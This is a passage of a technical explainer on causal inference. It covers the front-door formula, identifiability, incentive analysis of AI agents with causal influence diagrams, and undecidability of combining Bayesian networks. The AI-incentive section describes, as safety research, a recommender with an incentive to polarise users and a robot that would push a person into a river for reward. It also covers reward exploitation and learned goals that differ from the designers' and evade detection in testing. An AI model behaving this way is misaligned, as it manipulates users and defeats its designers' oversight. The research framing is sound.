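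### Deriving the front-door formula

The tobacco industry argued that some genotype might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Smokers would then get more cancer even if smoking were harmless. Nobody had measured such a genotype, so researchers couldn't adjust for it to block the back-door path.

Pearl's example adds one measured variable, the tar in a person's lungs:

- smoking → tar → cancer
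- smoking ← genotype → cancer

The missing arrows say that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the genotype affects tar only by making people smoke. Tar then meets the three conditions of the front-door criterion:

1. It lies on every path of forward arrows from smoking to cancer.
2. No unblocked back-door path leads from smoking to tar.
3. Smoking blocks every back-door path from tar to cancer.

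Pearl derives the effect with do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain a do-operator. Each rule applies only if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in a diagram with certain arrows cut.

| Rule | What it permits | Arrows to cut first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignore an observation | P(y \| do(x), z, w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Into X |
| 2. Treat an action as an observation | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), z, w) | Into X and out of Z |
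| 3. Ignore an action | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Into X and into Z |

(In rule 3, arrows stay in place if they enter a member of Z that is still an ancestor of W after the arrows into X have gone.)

Rule 2 is the least obvious. Removing the arrows that point out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z to Y. If all of these are blocked, observing a value of Z has the same implications for Y as setting Z to that value.

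Write s for smoking, t for tar and c for cancer. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Split the effect by the amount of tar, which ordinary probability allows: P(c | do(s)) = sum over t of P(c | do(s), t) P(t | do(s)).
2. Replace P(t | do(s)) with P(t | s), by rule 2. With the arrow out of smoking cut, the only path from smoking to tar is smoking ← genotype → cancer ← tar, and the unobserved collider at cancer blocks it.
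3. Replace P(c | do(s), t) with P(c | do(s), do(t)), by rule 2 in reverse. With the arrows into smoking and out of tar cut, no path joins tar to cancer.
4. Replace P(c | do(s), do(t)) with P(c | do(t)), by rule 3. With the arrows into smoking and into tar cut, smoking has no arrows left, so it is separate from cancer.
5. Split what remains by smoking: P(c | do(t)) = sum over s′ of P(c | do(t), s′) P(s′ | do(t)). Here s′ runs over smokers and non-smokers, whatever value s has.
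6. Replace P(s′ | do(t)) with P(s′), by rule 3. With the arrow into tar cut, the only path between tar and smoking again runs through the collider at cancer.
7. Replace P(c | do(t), s′) with P(c | t, s′), by rule 2. With the arrow out of tar cut, the only path from tar to cancer is tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer, and knowing whether the person smokes blocks it.

The result is the front-door formula:

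P(c | do(s)) = sum over t of P(t | s) × [sum over s′ of P(c | t, s′) P(s′)]

The right-hand side contains neither the do-operator nor the genotype, so researchers can estimate every term from records of smoking, tar and cancer. The formula combines the effect of smoking on tar (the first factor) with the effect of tar on cancer (the bracket), which is adjusted for smoking to block the back-door path. The derivation doesn't use Rule 1.

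### Putting numbers into the formula

Pearl's book *Causality* illustrates the formula with invented data, which *If correlation doesn’t imply causation, then what does?* and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* both work through:

| Group | Share of population | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
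| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

In this imaginary population, 85.25% of smokers get cancer and only 9.75% of non-smokers do. Half of the people smoke, so the bracket in the formula is a simple average:

- With tar: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45
- Without tar: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50

Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, which gives:

- P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.4525
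- P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.4975

With Pearl's numbers, smoking would lower the risk of cancer by 4.5 percentage points, and tar would protect people slightly. The large difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers would come entirely from the genotype. None of this is true of real smoking, because Pearl chose the numbers to favour the tobacco industry's theory.

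The textbook's second invented table, which it calls "obviously unrealistic", shows the opposite pattern. Only 14.75% of smokers have cancer, against 90.25% of non-smokers, but tar raises the rate by five percentage points in both groups. The same formula gives a cancer risk of 54.75% with smoking and 50.25% without, so smoking is harmful in this table. The formula follows from the diagram, but we need the data to tell whether smoking helps or harms.

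The note *front door criterion* (2025) works through the second table and gets 4.5 points, close to the five-point effect of tar. The two numbers are close because smoking makes tar 90 percentage points more common, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. They would be close even if the diagram were wrong, so their agreement doesn't validate the model, although the note treats it as doing so.

### When no formula exists

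Pearl's lecture slide *Smoking and Cancer* compares four diagrams. The last column applies each of them to the first invented table:

| Diagram | P(cancer \| do(smoke)) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer, with no genotype | P(cancer \| smoke) | 85.25% |
| The genotype causes both, and smoking is harmless | P(cancer) | 47.5% |
| The genotype causes both, and smoking also causes cancer | Not computable | None |
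| As above, but smoking acts only through tar | Front-door formula | 45.25% |

An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the distribution of the measured variables always determine it uniquely. To show that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that fit the diagram and give the same distribution but different effects. The first two rows give two such models for the third diagram. Smoking might account for the whole difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers, or the genotype might. Records of smoking and cancer alone would look the same either way, however many people they covered.

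In 1995 Pearl didn't know whether the three rules could find every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, proved in 2006 that they can. An algorithm that takes only the diagram and a list of the measured variables either returns a formula for the effect or finds a pattern called a hedge, which proves that no formula exists. The structure is therefore enough to determine whether an effect is identifiable, but not how large it is.

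Software now does this check. In *Smoking, Cancer and causality*, a tutorial for the programming library pyAgrum, the program prints "Effect not identifiable" for the third diagram. An earlier version of the library printed the hedge, which consists of smoking and cancer.

Pearl shows that adding an arrow to a diagram, which means assuming less, can make an effect impossible to compute but never makes one computable. An extra arrow can only remove d-separations, and the rules depend on them. For example, if smoking also causes cancer by some route other than tar, the front-door formula fails and no other formula can replace it.

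### Refuting a diagram with data

Data can sometimes show that a diagram's assumptions are false, most simply by revealing a dependence where the diagram implies independence. Suppose someone claims that tar is a harmless by-product of smoking and that only the genotype causes cancer. Cancer should then be equally common among smokers with and without tar. In the first invented table, cancer affects 85% of smokers with tar and 90% of those without, so a large enough sample would refute this diagram.

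A diagram can also be testable when it implies no independence between the measured variables. Suppose researchers randomly choose some patients to receive a letter recommending a pill, and patients then decide whether to take it:

- letter → pill → recovery
- pill ← general health → recovery

The letter is an instrument, meaning that it affects recovery only through the pill and shares no causes with recovery. General health is unmeasured, so the pill's effect is not identifiable, although the data can limit it to a range. D-separation offers no test, because taking the pill is a collider between the letter and general health. But in another paper of 1995, Pearl proved that any data from such a diagram must satisfy the instrumental inequality. For an instrument z, a treatment x and an outcome y, it requires that for every x

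sum over y of [largest value over z of P(x, y | z)] ≤ 1

Here are some invented results that violate it:

| | Took the pill | No pill, recovered | No pill, didn't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| No letter | 0% | 40% | 60% |

For patients who took no pill, the largest values are 60% and 60%, which add up to an impossible 120%. In the group with letters, at least 60% of patients recover without the pill. In the other group, nobody took it and only 40% recovered. If the letters were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in a large trial. So either the letter helped patients in some other way, perhaps by persuading them to rest, or the assignment wasn't random.

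Passing the test doesn't confirm the diagram, since a letter with a small direct effect on recovery might not violate the inequality. For the smoking and tar diagram, no data on the three measured variables could even refute it. If the genotype completely determined who smoked, it would be interchangeable with smoking, and cancer could depend on genotype and tar in any way, so every possible table would fit, including both invented ones.

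### The objection to missing arrows

Most of the statisticians who commented on the 1995 paper admired the mathematics but doubted the assumptions. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought situations where one could confidently assume the front-door conditions were "likely to be exceptional", and convincing applications have been rare.

Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected to the tar example because smokers might be more likely to live in cities, where polluted air also leaves tar in the lungs. Smoking and tar would then have a common cause, and step 2 of the derivation would fail. In the extreme case, city air would explain the whole association between smoking and tar, and smoking would have no effect on cancer. Imbens and Rubin feared that diagrams could give researchers "a false sense of confidence".

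Pearl replied that the diagram displays this assumption, since anyone can see that only smoking has an arrow to tar. Seeing two variables with no arrow between them also prompts readers to ask whether the analyst forgot one. This is a fair defence of diagrams as a way of stating assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions true, and asking the question helps only readers who know enough about lungs and air pollution to answer it.

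Paul Rosenbaum gave an example from a trial of clofibrate, a drug for lowering blood fats, in which overall mortality was similar in the drug and placebo groups. Among patients assigned to the drug, 15% of those who took it reliably died within five years, against 25% of those who didn't. The drug therefore appears to save lives if we use a diagram in which assignment affects the amount taken, and the amount taken affects survival. But the figures in the placebo group were 15% and 28%. Evidently, people who take their pills reliably live longer for other reasons.

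Pearl answered that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong diagram. The correct one includes an unmeasured common cause of taking pills and surviving, as in the example of the letter, so the drug's effect is not identifiable. Pearl added that the trial's data contradict an independence that Rosenbaum's diagram implies, so a careful analyst could have caught the mistake. That answer works for clofibrate but doesn't help with smoking and tar, where there is no such independence to check.

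*causal inference i recommend the classical approach* (2019) objects to the claim that controlling for smoking closes the back-door path between exercise and lung cancer. Smoking affects lung cancer so strongly that a rough adjustment may leave much of the bias in place. A yes-or-no record, for instance, groups people who smoke two cigarettes a day with people who smoke forty. A diagram that is correct for smoking itself may therefore be wrong for the variable that researchers recorded.

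Pearl's strongest reply is that every causal conclusion from observational data needs some causal assumption, and that experiments can supply some of these assumptions. An early non-randomised study suggested that vitamin C prolonged the lives of cancer patients, but a randomised trial found no benefit. Later studies can use that result to leave the arrow from vitamin C to survival out of their diagrams, without testing the effect again.

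Researchers can also ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this for smoking in 1959, decades before the front-door formula. As Rosenbaum notes, the conclusion that heavy smoking causes lung cancer holds even if smokers and non-smokers differ substantially in other ways. To explain away the whole association, a genotype would have to be very strongly linked to both smoking and cancer. This argument doesn't require assuming that the genotype is absent or that smoking acts only through tar, but it depends on the size of the association, which no diagram shows.

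## Reading an AI agent's incentives from a diagram

An influence diagram is a belief network that also contains decisions and goals. Decision analysts have long used such diagrams to help people choose. They add two kinds of node to the ordinary variables:

- A decision has no probability table. The arrows into it come from whatever the decision-maker observes first, and a policy is a rule for choosing in light of those observations.
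- A utility node is a quantity that the decision-maker tries to make as large as possible on average. No arrows leave it.

In a causal influence diagram, every arrow also stands for a causal effect, so the do-operator applies. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams from the point of view of an AI system's designer, who wants to know which variables the system would gain from observing or changing, given the objective it learns to maximise.

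One of their examples is a program that predicts applicants' grades for a university. The decision is the prediction, and the utility is its accuracy:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → prediction ← gender
- prediction → accuracy

The diagram assumes that race affects which school a student attends and that gender doesn't.

The other example is a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is clicks:

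- original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions

The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt and colleagues give a definition and a graphical test for each of four concepts. The tests cover diagrams with one decision.

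| Concept | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing the variable before deciding would raise the best achievable utility. | Add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable must not be d-separated from the utility, given the decision and the other observations. |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. | Delete the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the first test. A path of forward arrows must still lead from the variable to the decision. |
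| Value of control | Choosing how the variable gets its value would raise the best achievable utility. | After the same deletions, a path of forward arrows must lead from the variable to the utility. |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects utility by way of the variable. | A path of forward arrows must lead from the decision through the variable to the utility. |

In the grade example, high school passes the test for value of information because it is connected to accuracy through education and grade. Gender fails because its only link to accuracy is through the prediction. Race also fails because the program already observes the high school, which blocks the path from race to the grade.

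To check for a response incentive, we delete the arrow from gender to prediction. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. When that incentive is present, every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction if their race had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness, a standard under which changing a sensitive attribute must not change the decision, exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. A university that asked only whether the program would benefit from knowing applicants' race would miss the problem, since race has no value of information here.

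Hiding the high school from the program removes the response incentive but makes the predictions less accurate. Gender, the only observation left, is unrelated to grades in this diagram, so the program can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. Race now has value of information, and the unfairness could return if the university added an observation that reflects race, such as a postcode. In other systems a response incentive is desirable, such as when designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

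Value of control overstates what an agent will try to do, because even variables the agent cannot influence can have it. In the recommendation example, every variable apart from the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would likewise gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not it could bring this about.

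The instrumental control incentive corrects this by requiring a path that starts at the decision. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, posts → influenced opinions → clicks, and original opinions don't. Some invented click rates show what the definition measures:

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 30% | 20% |
| Polarising posts | 25% | 60% |

Suppose that polarising posts polarise opinions and balanced posts do not change them. The system then gets a click rate of 60% from polarising posts and 30% from balanced ones, so it shows polarising posts. To isolate the role of opinions, suppose the user still sees polarising posts but holds the opinions that balanced posts would have left. The click rate drops to 25%. Because this differs from 60%, the system has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

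### What the tests guarantee

All four tests are sound and complete, meaning that no parameters produce the incentive if a variable fails the test, and some parameters do if it passes.

Soundness is easy to see for the instrumental control incentive. The agent's decision cannot change the variable unless there is a forward path from the decision to the variable, and changing the variable cannot affect the utility unless a forward path connects the variable to the utility. One proves completeness by constructing an example, which in the recommendation diagram can be a model where opinions copy the posts and clicks copy the opinions.

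Completeness is harder to prove for value of information, because a variable can affect utility without affecting the best decision. For example, if someone will receive a bonus whatever they do, they gain nothing by learning its size in advance. Everitt and colleagues found that an attempted proof from 1999 did not account for this possibility, and they gave what they believe is the first correct proof.

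A negative result therefore holds for every set of parameters, but a positive result shows only that an incentive is possible. When d-separation fails, two variables can be independent only if the numbers happen to cancel, whereas an incentive can be absent over a wide range of numbers. Suppose that half of applicants come from each of two schools and that the program predicts either a high or a low grade. If 90% of students from one school and 30% from the other get high grades, knowing the school raises the program's accuracy from 60% to 80%. If the figures are 90% and 70%, the best prediction is "high" for everyone, so knowing the school has no value and race has no response incentive. The same is true if the second figure is 65% or 75%.

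### Removing the incentive to change opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts → predicted clicks
- model of opinions → predicted clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions ← posts

Posts still affect opinions, but no arrow now leaves influenced opinions, so the instrumental control incentive on them is gone. Predicted clicks still have that incentive, which gives the system a reason to choose posts the user will like. With the invented numbers, the system compares 30% with 25% and shows balanced posts, and the company loses half of its actual clicks as a result.

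The redesign works only if the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. If the designers trained it on people who had already read a long series of polarising posts, it would predict a 60% click rate for such posts, and the recommender would go back to showing them. The diagram would look the same, so it would still show no incentive to influence the user's opinions.

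Opinions can still change as a side effect, even if the model is well trained. If users with unchanged opinions clicked on polarising posts 35% of the time, the redesigned system would show those posts and polarise its users, even though it would gain nothing from changing their opinions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

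In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the redesign. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In their simplest example, a robot can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new method calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path.

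Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommenders for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Removing an incentive is enough only if unintended effects are harmless, and they regard proving that as an open problem. Their method also requires knowing what would have happened to the delicate part under some default behaviour. Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general reveal the effects the method has to calculate, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

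### Imperfect agents and mistaken goals

The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. If polarised opinions raised the click rate from 25% to 26% instead of 60%, the result would be the same. Everitt and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a method that works without numbers. Once a designer has the numbers, software can measure some incentives. For instance, the program described in *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calculates the value of information as well as running the four graphical tests.

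The definitions also assume an optimal agent. Carey and colleagues require only that it be "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, but a crude recommender may never discover that polarising users would help. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, lists limited computing power and the choice of learning algorithm among the things besides incentives that shape behaviour. If a weak system ignores an incentive shown in the diagram, designers who guarded against it have merely been too cautious.

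The danger is greater if the system pursues something other than the utility in the diagram. Suppose that users' opinions have no time to change during training, so predicted and actual clicks nearly always agree. A system that has learned to seek actual clicks will then score as well as one that has learned to seek predicted clicks. Once people use them for months, the one seeking actual clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions, although the designers' diagram rules this out. Watching a system beforehand may not reveal which kind of clicks it seeks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem by working out what all the causal models that fit the data on an agent imply about its choices in new conditions.

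### Several decisions and several agents

Most AI agents make many decisions, but we can still use the tests if we treat an agent's later decisions as following a fixed policy. *MONA* (2025) does this for a training method meant to stop agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, and each state affects a reward and the state after it. Forward paths from the action therefore run through every later state, and the agent has a control incentive on all those states. The method replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the current action. The agent then has a control incentive only on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that the action immediately produces.

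Other work considers several decisions together. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that a test is complete for agents that remember the important observations from earlier decisions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) covers agents that forget them. It proves that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but does not prove this for the rest.

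Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that such diagrams can represent games far too large to write out move by move. We can test whether one agent's best policy may depend on another's by adding a dummy parent to the other agent's decision, much as Geiger and colleagues did to find the necessary probability tables. The other agent's policy may matter if the dummy is not d-separated from the first agent's utility, given the first agent's decision and observations.

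Fox and colleagues apply this test to the prisoner's dilemma and find that each prisoner's decision may depend on the other's. They conclude that each would be better off knowing the other's policy. But with the prison terms in their example, betrayal is best whatever the other prisoner does, so this knowledge would be useless. The test shows only that the dependence is possible, and it could occur with different prison terms.

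With several agents, even a negative result can mislead. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the score, and no forward path leads from its action through the state of the world to that score, so the test finds no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which depends on the state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

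The redesigned recommender could fail in the same way if the company keeps retraining the click model on actual clicks. The model then becomes a critic, and the recommender may again learn to polarise users. Everitt, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend the single-decision test only where nothing else adapts to the change under study.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) converts a causal model into a game to analyse the causal effects of whole strategies. Each move in the game is an intervention on a variable that an agent controls.

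### Where the diagram comes from

All of these results depend on a correct diagram, and data alone may not reveal a mistake in it. Reversing the arrow from race to high school leaves every independence in the grade example unchanged. But there would then be no forward path from race to the prediction, so the program would pass the test for unfairness. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers know many of the arrows because they chose what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. This is true of the arrows into the prediction and into predicted clicks, but not of the arrows between posts, opinions and clicks, which depend on how people react.

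Designers might be able to recover the missing structure from the agent itself. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to keep performing well when conditions change. A sufficiently robust agent should therefore contain something like the diagram its designers are looking for.

Recovering the graph is a separate problem, and a correct graph may not improve predictions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares structure recovery with prediction accuracy across 1,240 runs on 295 datasets. The correlation between recovering the structure and errors in predicting hypothetical outcomes changed sign between familiar and adversarial conditions, and it disappeared once the analysis accounted for intervention strength. In unfamiliar conditions, supplying a causal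 graph improved predictions only when the model could observe just part of the environment.

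## Combining the diagrams of two experts

Suppose two experts draw different diagrams of the same variables, and both diagrams are correct. Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, asks which independences follow from the two diagrams together, and starts with a four-variable example. To make the example concrete, let W be the season, X rain, Y wet pavement and Z slippery pavement.

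- The first expert draws the chain W → X → Y → Z. The season and rain affect slipperiness only by wetting the pavement.
- The second expert draws W → X, with arrows from W, X and Y into Z. This pavement is under a roof, so the season and rain have no bearing on wetness, but they might affect slipperiness in other ways, such as through mud on people's shoes.

Neither diagram alone implies that rain is independent of slipperiness. In the first, rain affects slipperiness through wetness, and in the second it does so directly. The second diagram makes the season and rain independent of wetness, I(WX, nothing, Y), and the first makes them independent of slipperiness given wetness, I(WX, Y, Z). The contraction axiom combines these into I(WX, nothing, YZ), which means that the season and rain are independent of wetness and slipperiness together. Pooling the independences in the two diagrams without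 applying the axiom would miss this.

In this case a single new diagram, with only the arrows W → X and Y → Z, shows everything that the experts know. That isn't always possible. In the earlier example, a bell rings only when two fair coins match. One expert draws first coin → bell ← second coin, which shows that the coins are independent. Another draws first coin → second coin ← bell, which shows that the first coin is independent of the bell. Both are right, but no correct diagram shows both independences, because it would have to leave the first coin unconnected.

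If we knew only that at least one expert was right, we could rely on an independence only if both diagrams implied it, which is easy to check by applying d-separation to each diagram. Trusting both experts gives us more knowledge but makes it much harder to work out what that knowledge implies.

### No algorithm works for every pair

Li proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of diagrams, whether together they imply a given independence. The problem is therefore undecidable, even when the question concerns single variables instead of sets. A program may answer correctly for many pairs, including the one above, but for some pairs it will either give a wrong answer or never finish. For a single diagram, d-separation answers the question in time proportional to the number of arrows. Whether two diagrams imply a third is also undecidable.

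Li shows how to construct two diagrams and an independence such that whether the independence follows from the diagrams can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, which underlie nearly all of mathematics (assuming those axioms are consistent). In any such case, the independence does follow. If it didn't, some joint distribution would fit both diagrams and violate the independence, and a search through larger and larger joint tables would eventually show that such a distribution exists, which would be a disproof. The diagrams would be enormous, and Li doesn't write them out.

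### From computer programs to diagrams

Li's proof is a chain of reductions. A reduction turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a method for the second problem would also solve the first.

1. The chain starts from the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.
2. One can describe the steps of a program by equations between strings of symbols. The question becomes whether one equation follows from others in every finite monoid, which is roughly a finite set of operations that one can perform one after another.
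3. One can express these equations as a list of independences.
4. Two diagrams are enough to express the list.

The third step is surprising because it shows that independence statements can encode arithmetic. With the two coins and the bell, each pair is independent, but any two determine the third. The same is true of two dice and the remainder when their sum is divided by six. Saying that Y is a function of X also counts as an independence statement, since it means that Y is independent of itself given X. Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, uses the fact that three variables related as in these examples must have the same number of values, all equally likely. By linking several such triples among seven variables, Li forces their values to behave like numbers that can be added.

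The lists in the 2022 proof can be of any length, so they could require any number of diagrams. To need only two, Li replaced most of the independences with statements that one variable is a function of others. This left two groups of mutually independent variables, one for each diagram. A diagram can't directly require one variable to be a function of another, because mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram. Li therefore added variables and imposed the functional relationships only on the part of each variable that carries information about another.

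### What the axioms miss

Pearl and Azaria Paz had conjectured that the four semi-graphoid axioms could derive every independence that follows from any list. Milan Studený refuted the conjecture around 1989, and later proved that no finite set of axioms would be enough. Consider these four statements:

- I(A, CD, B)
- I(C, A, D)
- I(C, B, D)
- I(A, nothing, B)

The axioms can't combine them into anything new, but together they imply I(C, nothing, D).

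Even without a finite set of axioms, the problem could have been decidable by some other method. Pearl and colleagues suspected in 1989 that no method could handle arbitrary lists. More than thirty years later, Li and, independently, Lukas Kühne and Geva Yashfe proved them right.

A single diagram avoids this problem because its list has only one statement per variable, about that variable and earlier ones, so each statement restricts a different table. A second diagram restricts the same numbers in another way. In the pavement example, it requires the first expert's table to give the same chance of wet pavement whether or not it rains. In larger examples, the restrictions become equations that link many tables, which Li uses to imitate a computer program.

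Some other kinds of list are easy too. If none of the statements, including the one in question, has any known variables, a program can find the answer in linear time. If all of them mention every variable, it needs quadratic time.

### Fixing the number of values

Li's theorem lets each variable have any finite number of values. In practice, experts usually know how many values their variables have, such as the four levels of each disease in CPCS. Niepert (2009), in *Logical Inference Algorithms and Matrix Representations for Probabilistic Conditional Independence*, proved that the problem is then decidable for any list. A joint distribution over five two-valued variables consists of 32 unknown numbers, and each independence is a set of equations between sums of those numbers:

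P(x, y, z) × P(z) = P(x, z) × P(y, z)

The question is whether any 32 nonnegative numbers that add up to one satisfy the equations for the list but violate those for the conclusion. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for answering every question of this type about real numbers.

If the number of values is unknown, one can still apply Tarski's algorithm to variables with at most two values, then at most three, and so on. This will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (Li, 2021) showed that the problem remains undecidable when just one variable is limited to two values.

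The variables in real networks have known numbers of values, so the practical obstacle to combining the networks is computing time. Niepert describes Tarski's approach as infeasible even for small examples. Makowski (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* that no method can always finish in polynomial time for arbitrary lists, even when every variable has only two values.

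Niepert therefore developed two quicker checks that settle many cases. For each statement I(A, C, B), they use a list of all the sets of variables that contain everything in C but not everything in A and not everything in B. In the pavement example, the lists are:

| Statement | Sets |
|---|---|
| I(WX, nothing, Y), from the second expert | empty set, W, X, Z, WZ, XZ |
| I(WX, Y, Z), from the first expert | Y, WY, XY |
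| I(WX, nothing, YZ), the conclusion | empty set, W, X, Y, Z, WY, WZ, XY, XZ |

If the conclusion's list contains a set that is missing from all the premises' lists, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the premises' lists divide exactly into the conclusion's list and the lists of other independence statements, it does follow. In this example, the first two rows contain the same nine sets as the third, so the conclusion follows. It doesn't follow from the first expert's chain alone, because none of the chain's lists includes the empty set. Every independence in the chain has a known variable, which rules that set out. When neither check settles a case, the program gives no answer.

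### Independences that hold only approximately

Real independences are rarely exact. Wind can blow a little rain onto a pavement under a roof, so the second expert's statement isn't quite true. Li's proof relies on exact equations to imitate a program, and may have little bearing on approximate knowledge like this. But d-separation also assumes exact statements, so we need to know how wrong its conclusions can be when those statements are slightly wrong.

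The usual measure of error is conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|Z), with the known variables now at the end. It is the average amount, in bits, that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = sum over x, y, z of P(x, y, z) × log2 [P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) × P(y | z))]

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X is independent of Y given Z. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information. In the earlier example, where the season changes the chance of wet pavement from 84% to 84.8%, knowing the season provides only about 0.0001 bits about wetness. But a few hundredths of a bit can matter. For example, two fair coins that land the same way 60% of the time share about 0.03 bits.

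Mutual information obeys a chain rule:

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z)

All four axioms follow from it. For contraction, if both terms on the right are zero, so is the left side. If they are small but not zero, the left side is their sum. In the pavement example, suppose that the season and rain carry 0.01 bits of information about wetness, and another 0.02 bits about slipperiness for someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet. They then carry exactly 0.03 bits about wetness and slipperiness together.

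Mutual information can also prove the implication that the axioms miss. For any four variables,

I(A;B|C,D) + I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) = I(C;D|A,B) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D)

If the four terms on the left are zero, those on the right must be zero too, because none of them can be negative.

Now suppose that a single expert draws the chain A → B → C → D, and that its two independences are slightly wrong, with I(A;C|B) = 0.01 and I(A,B;D|C) = 0.02. D-separation says that A is independent of D given B. To find how wrong this can be:

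1. By the chain rule, I(A,B;D|C) is the sum of I(B;D|C) and I(A;D|B,C), so I(A;D|B,C) is at most 0.02.
2. I(A;C,D|B) is the sum of I(A;C|B) and I(A;D|B,C), so it is at most 0.03.
3. I(A;C,D|B) is also the sum of I(A;D|B) and I(A;C|B,D), so I(A;D|B) is at most 0.03.

Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that for every diagram, the error in any conclusion that d-separation gives is at most the sum of the errors in the expert's statements. In some networks the error equals that sum, so no smaller general bound is possible.

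For a large network, the bound may be too weak to be useful. If each of the 422 statements behind a network the size of CPCS were wrong by 0.001 bits, the bound would be 0.42 bits, nearly half the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Removing barren nodes first can help, because the bound then includes only the errors for the remaining variables.

Arbitrary lists have no such guarantee. Kenig and Dan Suciu had earlier found an implication between four variables that holds when the premises are exact, but when the premises are slightly wrong, the error in the conclusion can be any number of times larger than theirs. In *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Kenig (2023) proved that the intersection axiom has the same weakness, even if every combination of values is possible.

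For example, suppose that it snows on half of all days and that two displays show whether it is freezing. On 49.7% of days it snows and both displays show frost, and on another 49.7% it doesn't snow and neither shows frost. Each of the other six combinations has a probability of 0.1%. Someone who has read one display gets only 0.013 bits of information about snow from the other. If each display added exactly zero bits once the other was known, the intersection axiom would imply that the two together give no information about snow. Here they give 0.98 bits of the 1 bit possible.

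This is a serious problem for Markov networks, which are like belief networks but use plain lines instead of arrows. One common way to build them is to join two variables unless they are independent given all the others. Reading further independences from the resulting graph relies on the intersection axiom. If the original independences are only approximate, there is no bound on the errors in the further ones.

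### Rules for combining approximate diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, give rules for working with several approximate diagrams at once. They measure a diagram's error by comparing the true distribution with the one that the product formula gives:

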